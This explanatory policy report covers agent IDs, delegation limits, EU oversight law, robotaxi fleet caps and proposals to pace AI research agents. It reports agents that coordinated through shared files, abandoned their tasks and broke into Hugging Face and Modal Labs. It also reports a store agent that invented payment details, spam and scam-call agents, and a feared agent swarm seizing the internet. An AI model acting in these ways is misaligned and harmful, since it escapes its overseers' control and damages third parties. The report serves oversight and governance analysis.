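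In one of their scenarios, an agent malfunctions and starts flooding discussion forums with spam. Each forum can cancel the agent's access key, but the agent can still use other sites. With an ID, several forums can report the same agent to the company running it, which can then shut it down. In another scenario, a user's agent sets up sub-agents with several AI companies to make scam calls. Investigators follow the links between parent and child IDs from the calls back to the first agent and its user.

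A limit on the number of agents would depend on the same links. Without IDs, an outsider cannot tell eighteen agents from one agent that has made eighteen requests, and a company cannot find the agents it needs to recall. Even with IDs, the total would depend partly on the rule for issuing them, since under the 2024 proposal regenerating a chatbot's reply creates a new instance.

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, add two things an ID could carry. Identity binding ties an agent to a person or company, much as number plates and registries tie cars to drivers. The name need not be public, because a trusted intermediary could hold it and release it for legal action. Certification backs up claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much autonomy it is allowed. The paper leaves open whether there should be a registry of agent IDs.

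Website certification on the early web is a cautionary example. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

*Delegation Rights* proposes that platforms be required to admit certified agents to their users' accounts and allowed to refuse the rest. It argues that if platforms alone decided, users and developers would invest too little in agents, because a platform could shut them out later. If users had an unconditional right to send agents, developers would invest too little in safety, because other people would bear some of the harm. Under the proposed rule, United Airlines could not turn away a certified agent merely because it is automated. The proposal rests on an economic model with illustrative simulations, and it would be worth little if certifiers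 did their job as poorly as TRUSTe did.

People can also run an agent without an ID on private hardware, or use a borrowed or forged ID. Widely used IDs would let companies and governments track agents, and so their users, across services. In 2024 Chan and colleagues therefore recommended only limited experiments, chiefly where agents make large payments or contact people, and said that services should still admit agents without IDs.

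*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) offers a way to trace agents without registering all of them in advance. An investigator puts distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the agent's vendor searches for the canary to find the owner. Simple canaries were almost always detectable when the owner was not trying to hide, and canaries based on meaning survived paraphrasing. The method would not work for an agent that runs entirely on its owner's hardware, because it needs a vendor that can search for the canary.

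### What people want to delegate

These rules let people set limits but don't determine which limits they would choose. The survey by Wheeler and colleagues gives some indication of that. Between April and July 2026, 289 respondents each rated nine of its 45 scenarios, one chosen at random from each of nine areas of life, for a total of 2,601 ratings. The main question was how much of a task people would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount).

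Travel averaged 2.40, communication 2.37, workplace tasks 1.96, and mental health and emotional support 1.51. Respondents wanted the AI to do the whole task in 15.0% of ratings and none of it in 16.0%. On a five-point scale, they trusted an AI agent less (3.02) than a human worker (3.41) or a human-AI team (3.43).

With other factors held constant, each additional point of trust in the AI was associated with respondents wanting about 0.47 points more automation. They also wanted more automation if they expected to save money or had used AI for the task before, and less if they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no independent difference.

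Of 2,156 usable written answers, 66.2% asked for help or collaboration and 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept the right to review, approve, override or decide. The question was how the AI should perform the task, so some people may have assumed they would have the final say.

The sample probably leans towards delegation, because everyone in it had used AI, 61.9% viewed it favourably, and only respondents who wanted at least a little automation saw the written question. Still, some answers would translate directly into a grant of authority. One participant wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

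### Leaving commitments to the user

Sunehag (2026), also at Google DeepMind, takes a stricter position than most of those respondents, arguing in *From Grind to Grasp* that developers should train agents to leave agreements, commitments and project priorities to their users. Within an approved mandate, an agent could work at length and direct other agents without asking about each step, but it would refer anything beyond the mandate to the user. If Birch's sales agent offered a discount in return for a two-year contract, the ordering agent would have to take the offer to the manager, even if the first payment fell within its budget.

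One reason is that agents working together have to organise themselves, which can create goals that no user set, including keeping the group going. Sunehag's main example is the security incident that OpenAI disclosed in August 2026. Agents in hundreds of separate runs had used shared files as message boards. Agents that read the messages abandoned their assigned tasks for joint projects, which ended in break-ins at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

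The other reason is that agents without fixed roles do more work. In a toy problem, two programs each hold one binary digit and must report whether the digits differ. A single program holding both digits needs five operations. Two programs with fixed roles need 13, and two without roles need 18, because both send their digit and both report. Finding out by trial and error which of n workers suits which of n roles can take at least n(n−1)/2 attempts, or 45 for ten workers.

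Sunehag also cites Toby Ord's estimate, based on OpenAI's published results on a security benchmark, that four agents used about twice as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as one agent to reach the same score, and that sixteen used about twice as many as four. A person can avoid some of this extra token use by directing one lead agent that keeps the plan and assigns the work. But supervision also takes resources, and many agents working in parallel may finish sooner.

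The argument about authority does not depend on cost, because self-organising groups of agents could still commit their users to things the users never chose, even if the groups became cheaper. A more serious difficulty is that training does not guarantee obedience. In the 2026 incident, agents recognised that hacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some expressed ethical hesitation, but this rarely changed what they did. A permission check that they could not get round would not have depended on their restraint.

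### The legal duty of human oversight

Unlike these proposals, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is legally binding. It requires providers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar. Oversight measures must suit the system's risk, autonomy and context of use.

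At least two competent people must separately confirm any match made by a system that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and migration control. This resembles Ibrahim and Li's group delegation, except that the law sets the number of approvers. Another provision, Article 26, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

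Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 14 requires human overseers who can intervene, but in most cases it does not require them to approve each action. It has no rule on how one agent may pass authority to another or how many sub-agents it may start. A company could therefore limit every grant of authority carefully and still break the law if its overseers did not understand the system. Tomašev and colleagues warn of a "moral crumple zone", in which an organisation puts a person into a chain of agents mainly to take the blame. Article 14 would give a regulator grounds to object to this, but only for high-risk systems. The furniture-buying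 agent probably would not count as high-risk, so its limits would depend on the manager and her company.

### What limits on access leave open

Every check in the furniture example could pass while the ordering agent paid $2,400 for chairs worth $1,500, because the checks establish that the agent may spend the money at Birch but do not assess whether the price is fair. Wheeler and colleagues cite a trial in which an AI agent ran a small store for a month. It invented payment details, priced goods below cost, and let customers talk it into unwarranted discounts. A smaller budget would have reduced the losses but would not have improved the agent's judgement.

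Restricting an agent's access also does not stop it from influencing people who have more. An agent that can only read supplier documents can still write the summary that the manager relies on. If the summary wrongly favours Cedar and she signs a contract, she uses her own authority, and no permission check fails. Chan and colleagues write in their paper on IDs that contact with people is one of the settings where identification is most useful, because an agent that can persuade people to act could have far more impact. An ID would help to show afterwards where the advice came from. A grant could also limit whom an agent may contact, but the agent would be of little use if it could not report to its own manager.

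Small grants from several people can also add up to a large one. Within a single chain, attenuation keeps the sub-agents' combined access inside the first grant, and a shared record does the same for spending, but neither limits what an agent collects from different people. Suppose the finance department lets the purchasing agent pay invoices of up to $500, and the procurement department lets it add suppliers to the approved list. Each grant is reasonable, but together they let the agent add a supplier and then pay it, which many companies don't allow any single employee to do.

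Tomašev and colleagues describe a related problem, in which someone splits a harmful job into parts that each look innocent. They propose writing permission rules as code, so that an organisation can test the combined effect of many grants before it deploys its agents. Somebody would still have to specify which combinations are unacceptable, and the test would work only if the organisation knew that the grants belonged to the same agent. If finance and procurement recorded the purchasing agent under different names, the test would miss the combination.

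## Robotaxis: public authorities that set the number of machines

Rules on grants of authority limit what each agent may do, but not how many agents may run. Public authorities already set that number for one kind of autonomous machine, the robotaxi, a taxi that software drives with nobody at the wheel. The passenger chooses the destination, and the software determines every turn and stop. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, operates in 15 cities, according to Fox 5 DC's *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

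In the United States, the federal government regulates how robotaxis are built, through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and each state regulates who may operate them on its roads. Cities often have no formal say over the robotaxis on their streets.

### Permits and their conditions

A testing permit lets a company try out its cars on public roads, usually with an employee behind the wheel. New York City used such permits to limit Waymo to eight test cars from 2025, each with a trained specialist on board, in downtown Brooklyn and in Manhattan south of 112th Street. The company reported no collisions, according to Tech Times' *Waymo Stopped Testing Robotaxis in New York City* (2026). Testing stopped when the permits expired on 31 March 2026, without anyone voting for a ban. When a permit expires by default, the company has to justify continuing, rather than the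 regulator having to justify withdrawing the permit.

Renewal would not have allowed a paid driverless service. State law requires a licensed driver to keep a hand on the wheel, and the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission would also have to license the service (Newsmax, *New York Gov. Hochul Pulls Plug on Robotaxi Expansion*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed permits for driverless services outside the city, but withdrew the plan in February 2026 because the legislature did not support it. *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, June 2026) attributes the company's exclusion to the mayor, the taxi lobby and the unions. Uber and Waymo spent more than $15 million lobbying state officials in the first half of the year, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year* (Jefferson, 2026), though most of that apparently went through an Uber-backed group campaigning on insurance.

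A deployment permit allows service without a driver. California requires a paid service to have permits from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission, according to InsideEVs. The Nevada Transportation Authority gave Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, a permit that is subject to any conditions the authority later attaches.

Those conditions can cover the number of cars, where they go and how fast they drive. Tesla asked Nevada for up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas and received permission for ten, with a speed limit of 45 mph and no airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). Tesla had applied to operate throughout Clark County, but the permit confines the cars to an approved stretch of the Las Vegas Strip (AutoSpies, *Tesla Asks Las Vegas For 5,000 Robotaxi Permits*). A cap limits how many cars can go wrong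 at once, and a speed limit reduces the harm from any one crash.

London has fewer options because, under the UK's framework for driverless vehicles, its transport body, Transport for London, can accept or refuse a service but cannot license or manage it, according to Eastern Eye's *Sadiq Khan warns of congestion and job losses*. Mayor Khan wants the power to consider a cap. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a committee of the London Assembly recommended that the government let Transport for London issue and withdraw permits and set fleet limits.

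### The federal limit of 2,500 vehicles

The best-known American cap applies only to cars that do not meet federal safety standards. The standards were written for cars with human drivers and require, for example, a brake pedal. A manufacturer generally may not sell or deploy a car that fails to comply. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code allows temporary exemptions on any of four grounds if they serve the public interest. One ground is that the standards would prevent the company from selling a car at least as safe overall as one that complies. Exemptions on that ground are limited to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12-month period. Waymo's cars have steering wheels and pedals and need no exemption, so this cap does not restrict its fleet.

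Zoox's car has no brake pedal, so in August 2025 the company applied for exemption from parts of eight standards and asked for the statutory maximum of 2,500 vehicles a year. NHTSA (2026) granted the request from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028, subject to "Operational Authorizations" that the agency issues and can expand as Zoox's technology matures. The statute therefore limits the number of cars, while the agency controls how they may operate and can respond to what it learns. Zoox still needs state permits (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026). It may now deploy up to 5,000 vehicles in two years, whereas NHTSA exempted only 347 imported driverless vehicles from 2016 through 2024 under a separate programme.

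Neither Congress nor NHTSA changed the exemption cap of 2,500 in 2026, though both considered ways around it. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress in July to "lift restrictive deployment caps", according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). A substitute text for the SELF DRIVE Act, the main House bill on driverless cars, has no section on the cap, judging by the table of contents in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026). A House committee voted 62 to 2 to approve a highway bill with rules for driverless trucks, but the full House never voted on it. Land Line's *Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?* (2026) expected Congress to extend the existing law and leave the bill to the next Congress.

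NHTSA can make the cap less important without changing the statute. It has let companies seek commercial exemptions for cars they have already built, and it plans to revise the standards on brakes, mirrors and other equipment. Once it finishes, individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary", according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The 2,500 limit would then remain in law but restrict few cars. Tesla is also putting pressure on these rules. In September 2026 it began offering rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, and Roy (2026), in *Analysis-Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla’s Cybercab robotaxi service*, expected this to test the regulatory limits.

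### Cruise in San Francisco

The clearest example of an authority shrinking a fleet and then stopping it is California's treatment of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in 2023. On 10 August the state's Public Utilities Commission voted 3–1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour, although city officials had objected that the cars obstructed firefighters. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the robotaxi's passenger was hurt. On 18 August the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. The DMV obtained this cap within a day, without a hearing, because it could suspend Cruise's permits.

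The lower limit was still in place on the evening of 2 October, when a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, struck her and stopped on top of her. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Halving the fleet had made it less likely that a Cruise car would be in this situation, but it did not improve how the car responded.

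Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials. According to the DMV's suspension order, the video Cruise showed the department on 3 October ended at the first stop, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the full footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise said it had shown the DMV the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had intended to show the whole video but had internet trouble, and that they had failed to mention the dragging. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash with NHTSA, and agreed to pay $500,000.

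The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect on 24 October, 22 days after the crash and 11 days after it received the full footage. Cruise stopped its driverless service in other states two days later, and in November it recalled 950 cars to correct the software. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension was easy to carry out because one company could take every car off the road, but it was delayed because the DMV depended on that company to find out what had happened.

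### How many cars one remote assistant supports

Robotaxi companies employ remote assistants, who advise a car when its software cannot resolve a situation, for example by confirming that it may go around an obstruction. The number of cars per assistant is the assistant's span of control. In November 2023 Cruise said it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of some 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The fleet figure includes parked cars, so each assistant supports fewer than 43 moving ones.

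Peak demand for human help matters more than average demand. When a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled in the streets. Waymo said afterwards that its cars can usually handle a dark signal but sometimes request confirmation, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests. In a hypothetical fleet of 3,000 cars, if each car needs one minute of help an hour, the work totals 50 hours every hour, which 70 people can manage. If 1,000 of those cars then need a minute of help every ten minutes, the total rises to about 133 hours, and cars have to wait in traffic.

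A legal limit on cars per remote assistant would tie the size of the fleet to the number of people available. The House highway bill would have partly done this for trucks. It would have required the Department of Transportation to cap the number of vehicles per remote assistant, according to CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) reports that the bill would also have counted time spent monitoring a driverless truck towards the legal limits on driving hours.

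### The argument over caps

Washington, D.C., debated a cap on robotaxis for much of 2026. Councilmember Charles Allen's bill would have legalised commercial robotaxis, initially limiting each operator to 200 until 2028. A later version allowed 200 per company and 800 in total. The bill failed in committee in November on a 3–3 vote. Mayor-elect Janeese Lewis George, who voted against it, said that the technology was still in its test phase and that the city should not be a "guinea pig". The vote left in place a rule stricter than any cap in the bill, which allows companies to test only with a human driver.

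The best safety argument for a cap is that it limits how many cars can fail at once, because cars running the same software can all fail together, while human drivers make different mistakes at different times. On 4 July 2026, after fireworks drew more than 100,000 people to San Francisco's waterfront, Waymo cars got stuck in gridlock and trapped shuttles carrying thousands of passengers, according to News Anyway's *San Francisco AV Regulations* (2026). With only 50 cars in the city, far fewer could have got stuck. Mayor Daniel Lurie, who had earlier championed Waymo, asked the state to make companies prove that their fleets can handle emergencies and surges in traffic before they deploy in large numbers.

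Lurie's proposal also shows how a cap could allow time to learn without becoming permanent, since a regulator could raise the limit each time a company passes a test. WTOP News' *‘Job killer’, independence creator* (2026) describes testimony in which Chinyere Hubbard, president of the D.C. Chamber of Commerce, argued for replacing the 200-car limit with expansion based on safety milestones. Both proposals would let evidence determine the size of the fleet, so they differ less than the quarrel over caps suggests, though Lurie and Hubbard would probably disagree about how much evidence is enough.

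Congestion and jobs are reasons for a cap that are separate from safety. Fox 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028* reports that Allen wanted rules before the cars arrived because cities had let Uber and Lyft in without any. But his original bill also included a tax of 15 cents a mile, which addresses congestion more directly than a cap because a company pays it for every mile a car drives empty. One participant in the hearing was a security officer who drives for Uber and Lyft for five or six hours after a nine-hour shift to pay for groceries. Income losses for drivers like her are real, and safer cars do not prevent them, so a cap meant to protect drivers' incomes would have no obvious reason to rise as the evidence on safety improved.

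Critics say such caps protect incumbents at the expense of safety. New York, for example, has limited the number of taxi medallions since 1937. When the market peaked around 2014, some sold for more than $1 million, which gave their owners a strong interest in keeping the limit.

The safety evidence for Waymo is now substantial. Reem Ibrahim's *D.C. Rejects Robotaxis To Protect Jobs* cites research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, published in July 2026, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Waymo's own analysis of more than 271 million driverless miles found 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. These results apply only to Waymo on the roads where it operates, so regulators cannot use them to judge how safe another company's cars are.

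A cap on robotaxis might mean more injury crashes. As a rough calculation, suppose a robotaxi drives 60,000 miles a year and human drivers on the same streets have four injury crashes per million miles. If robotaxis have 81% fewer, 200 of them would prevent about 39 injury crashes a year and 800 would prevent about 156. This overstates the benefit because it assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by a person, when some passengers would otherwise take a bus and some miles are empty. Reason's *D.C. Wants To Charge Robotaxis $6 Million. Unions Still Say No* (2026) argues that restrictions delay the prevention of injuries and deaths. The delay also hurts disabled people. Conner Cummings, testifying for a disability charity, told the D.C. hearing that robotaxis would make it much easier for people like him who cannot drive to get around.

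The numbers are hard to defend, because no single method seems likely to produce ten cars for Las Vegas, 200 per company for Washington and 2,500 a year for the country. A limit per company also does little to control the total on the road, which is presumably why Allen's later bill added a citywide limit of 800.

Crash rates cannot settle how many robotaxis to allow, though, because a robotaxi can block an ambulance without touching another vehicle. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Waymo's record is a strong reason to let its fleet grow. A temporary cap makes most sense for companies without such a record, and for any fleet whose behaviour in a citywide emergency nobody has tested.

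### What carries over to software agents

Authorities can enforce fleet caps because cars are easy to count. Each has a number plate and a manufacturer's identification number, needs somewhere to park and charge, and drives where police and residents can see it. If Tesla ran 50 cars in Las Vegas instead of ten, somebody would probably notice. Copies of a software agent have no such marks, so a comparable cap would have to count registered IDs or hardware.

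Location is also harder to use as a limit on software agents than on robotaxis. Nevada can keep Tesla's cars away from an airport, but an agent that books flights may run in one country, serve a customer in another and buy from a company in a third. The nearest equivalent to a map of permitted areas is a list of the accounts and services an agent may access.

The argument for limiting worst-case harm applies at least as strongly to software agents, because copies of an agent share the same faults, as robotaxis do, and a malfunctioning copy can act much faster than a car can drive. Regulators could also widen agents' permits with experience, for example by authorising a company's agents to make small payments and raising the limit after a period without serious errors, much as NHTSA plans to expand what Zoox's cars may do.

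Suspension would work for AI agents that one company hosts, as it did for Cruise's cars, but not for copies on users' own machines. Regulators would depend more on what the company tells them than they do with robotaxis. The Cruise crash happened on a public street, in front of witnesses and cameras, and the DMV still needed 11 days to obtain the full video. When an agent misuses a customer's account, the company's logs may be the only record.

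## AI agents that do AI research, and proposals to cap and pace them

The case for limiting software agents is strongest where they do AI research because, unlike booking flights, that work can make later agents more capable. If an agent finds a way to run later agents with less compute, the same hardware can run more of them, and they can then take up the same research.

This loop is known as recursive self-improvement. In its partial form, people direct the research and AI speeds it up. In the full form, a model builds its successor without human involvement, and people could lose their say over what the next agents are like and do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the full form "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He wrote that today's AI cannot do this but may be able to soon.

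### How much of the work agents already do

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. Freedom Bunker reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, takes that comparison from a letter by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the same month that his company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

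The code and usage figures measure activity, and a share of merged code is weak evidence of who chose the experiments or understood the results. Demirer and colleagues also found that more code does not bring proportionally more finished software. How fast models improve would be a better guide. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that progress had sped up drastically since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was getting better at building its successors. This is a chief executive's judgement rather than a measurement.

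In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see good evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They are less sure how much full automation would speed up AI development or how severe the risks would be.

### Compute as a ceiling on copies

Every running copy of an agent occupies hardware, so the number a company can run at once is roughly:

agents running = hardware throughput ÷ throughput one agent needs

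DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is one of the few to have published usable figures on throughput, the number of tokens generated per second. Over 24 hours in February 2025, its models generated 168 billion tokens on an average of about 227 servers, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. That is about 1.94 million tokens a second, and each user received about 20 tokens a second. If agents generated tokens at that speed without a break, the servers could run about 97,000 agents at once (1,940,000 ÷ 20).

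The estimate is rough. Agents tend to read more than chat users, which takes up hardware and lowers the number, but they also sit idle while tests run, which raises it. The figures are nearly two years old, and chips and software have improved since. The table shows how better software alone would change the number on the same 227 servers.

| Scenario | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per agent | Agents at once |
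|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published figures | 1.94 million | 20 | 97,000 |
| Better software doubles the servers' output | 3.89 million | 20 | 194,000 |
| Output doubles and each agent needs half as many tokens | 3.89 million | 10 | 389,000 |
| Published output, but each agent works five times as fast | 1.94 million | 100 | 19,000 |

Two efficiency gains quadruple the number of agents a company can run on the same hardware. A company could also use its hardware to run fewer, faster agents, though in practice this usually lowers total output. A cap on the number of agents would therefore not restrain a company that made each agent faster, and a cap on hardware would allow more or faster agents with every efficiency gain.

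Anthropic has drawn a similar conclusion about regulation. Its June 2026 framework would first apply to developers above certain compute thresholds, but eventually replace these with thresholds based on what models can do, because the compute needed for a dangerous model will probably fall. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the proposal.

How much extra agents would speed up research depends on what limits it. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, an older talk, argued that abundant AI labour could accelerate progress quite a lot even without a massive increase in compute for experiments. But agents and experiments compete for the same chips, so a laboratory that runs more agents has less hardware to test their ideas. Extra agents help if good ideas are scarce, but if experiments are the bottleneck, most of the new ideas wait to be tested.

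### Who sets the ceiling now

A laboratory's managers limit how many research agents can run when they divide its hardware between those agents, paying customers and the training of new models. No outsider has to approve the division. OpenAI made this kind of choice when it used research agents heavily. A laboratory that rents its hardware also depends on what its cloud supplier has available and agrees to provide.

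Governments have so far intervened in who gets access to models and chips. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit the release of its next one. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions within weeks, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). It cites legal scholars who consider this kind of regulation less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute.

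A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deals more directly with compute. Export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could use the same chips remotely in data centres abroad. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains. It is meant to close that gap, not to keep agents under human control, and it leaves American laboratories free to run as many agents as they can afford.

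For a Chinese laboratory, however, the rule could work as a ceiling. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Amodei wants the government to go further by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from there, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). He argues that a longer American lead would give companies room to develop their models more carefully.

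### A request for brakes

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It appeared a week after OpenAI first reported that its agents had hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) gives an early count of the signatories, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence.

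The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to stop or pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories disagree among themselves, which may explain why they asked only for the ability to slow down. The letter mainly argues that every company and country is under competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow down together.

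Amodei's September essay went further, proposing that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with China. He had thought that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the dangers of agents on the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he argued, are capable enough to misbehave in ways researchers can learn from.

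In the essay, Amodei also argued for acting quickly because he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers).

### Amodei's five principles

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines five principles for a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at the frontier.

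1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess a new frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), monitoring and security when it starts to train the model or use it internally, as well as at release. It would also report serious incidents.
2. **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
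3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors work inside some banks.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For the first 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** An agency could block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds if safety measures have not kept up. The essay gives no values for the thresholds.

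Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, since it keeps the loop from running away and gives people time to study a model before it helps to build the next. The wait restricts the role of one model for a limited time. The company's older agents could carry on with the research, so a 90-day wait would cost less than 90 days:

delay = length of the wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

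Suppose the new model doubles the speed of research. During the 90-day wait, the older agents complete work that the new ones would finish in 45 days, so the company loses 45 days. If the new model speeds research up by only 10%, the company loses about eight days. These speeds are invented, but they illustrate that the wait delays research most after a large jump in ability, which is also when people most need time to study the model.

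Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also moved its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, from November to January, and said it would delay it further if its security and alignment work had not progressed enough. InfoCom reports that dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow.

On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. In Congress, the proposed Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another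 bill would require companies to maintain a working way to shut down their advanced systems.

### The Manchester Compact

Also on 30 November, UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants the group's members to sign a "Manchester Compact" at their summit that November.

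10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes four guardrails in the proposed compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good, for example in science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

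Burnham relied on a letter from the institute, which believes, while remaining "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The letter also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. This is a cautious judgement by experts who have tested the models, but it supports preparation more strongly than it supports any particular limit.

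The compact would be hard to enforce because G20 declarations are not legally binding. President Donald Trump is also an obvious opponent. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Number, role or speed

The measures differ in what they would limit and in who would set the limit.

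| Measure | Who decides | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule of 19 November 2026 (in force) | US government | Number, indirectly, by restricting the compute Chinese companies can use |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nobody yet | Nothing by itself, but the tools it requests could limit speed |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait (in force) | Anthropic | Role, for two weeks |
| Amodei's 60 to 90-day wait | Congress, with an agency able to extend it | Role, and through it speed |
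| Amodei's capability thresholds | An agency such as the US government's AI standards centre, CAISSI | Speed |
| Manchester Compact | G20 governments | None of the three directly; it concerns the ability to intervene |

None of these measures limits how many agents an American laboratory may run. This gap is strange because the danger Amodei described in September was a swarm. A threshold based on tests of one copy of a model at a time could miss what a thousand copies can do together. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on compute, and the arithmetic above somewhat supports that preference. A regulator could still require a company to state how many copies it intends to run, and have the evaluators test groups of that size. His risk assessments for internal use would be a natural place to require that number.

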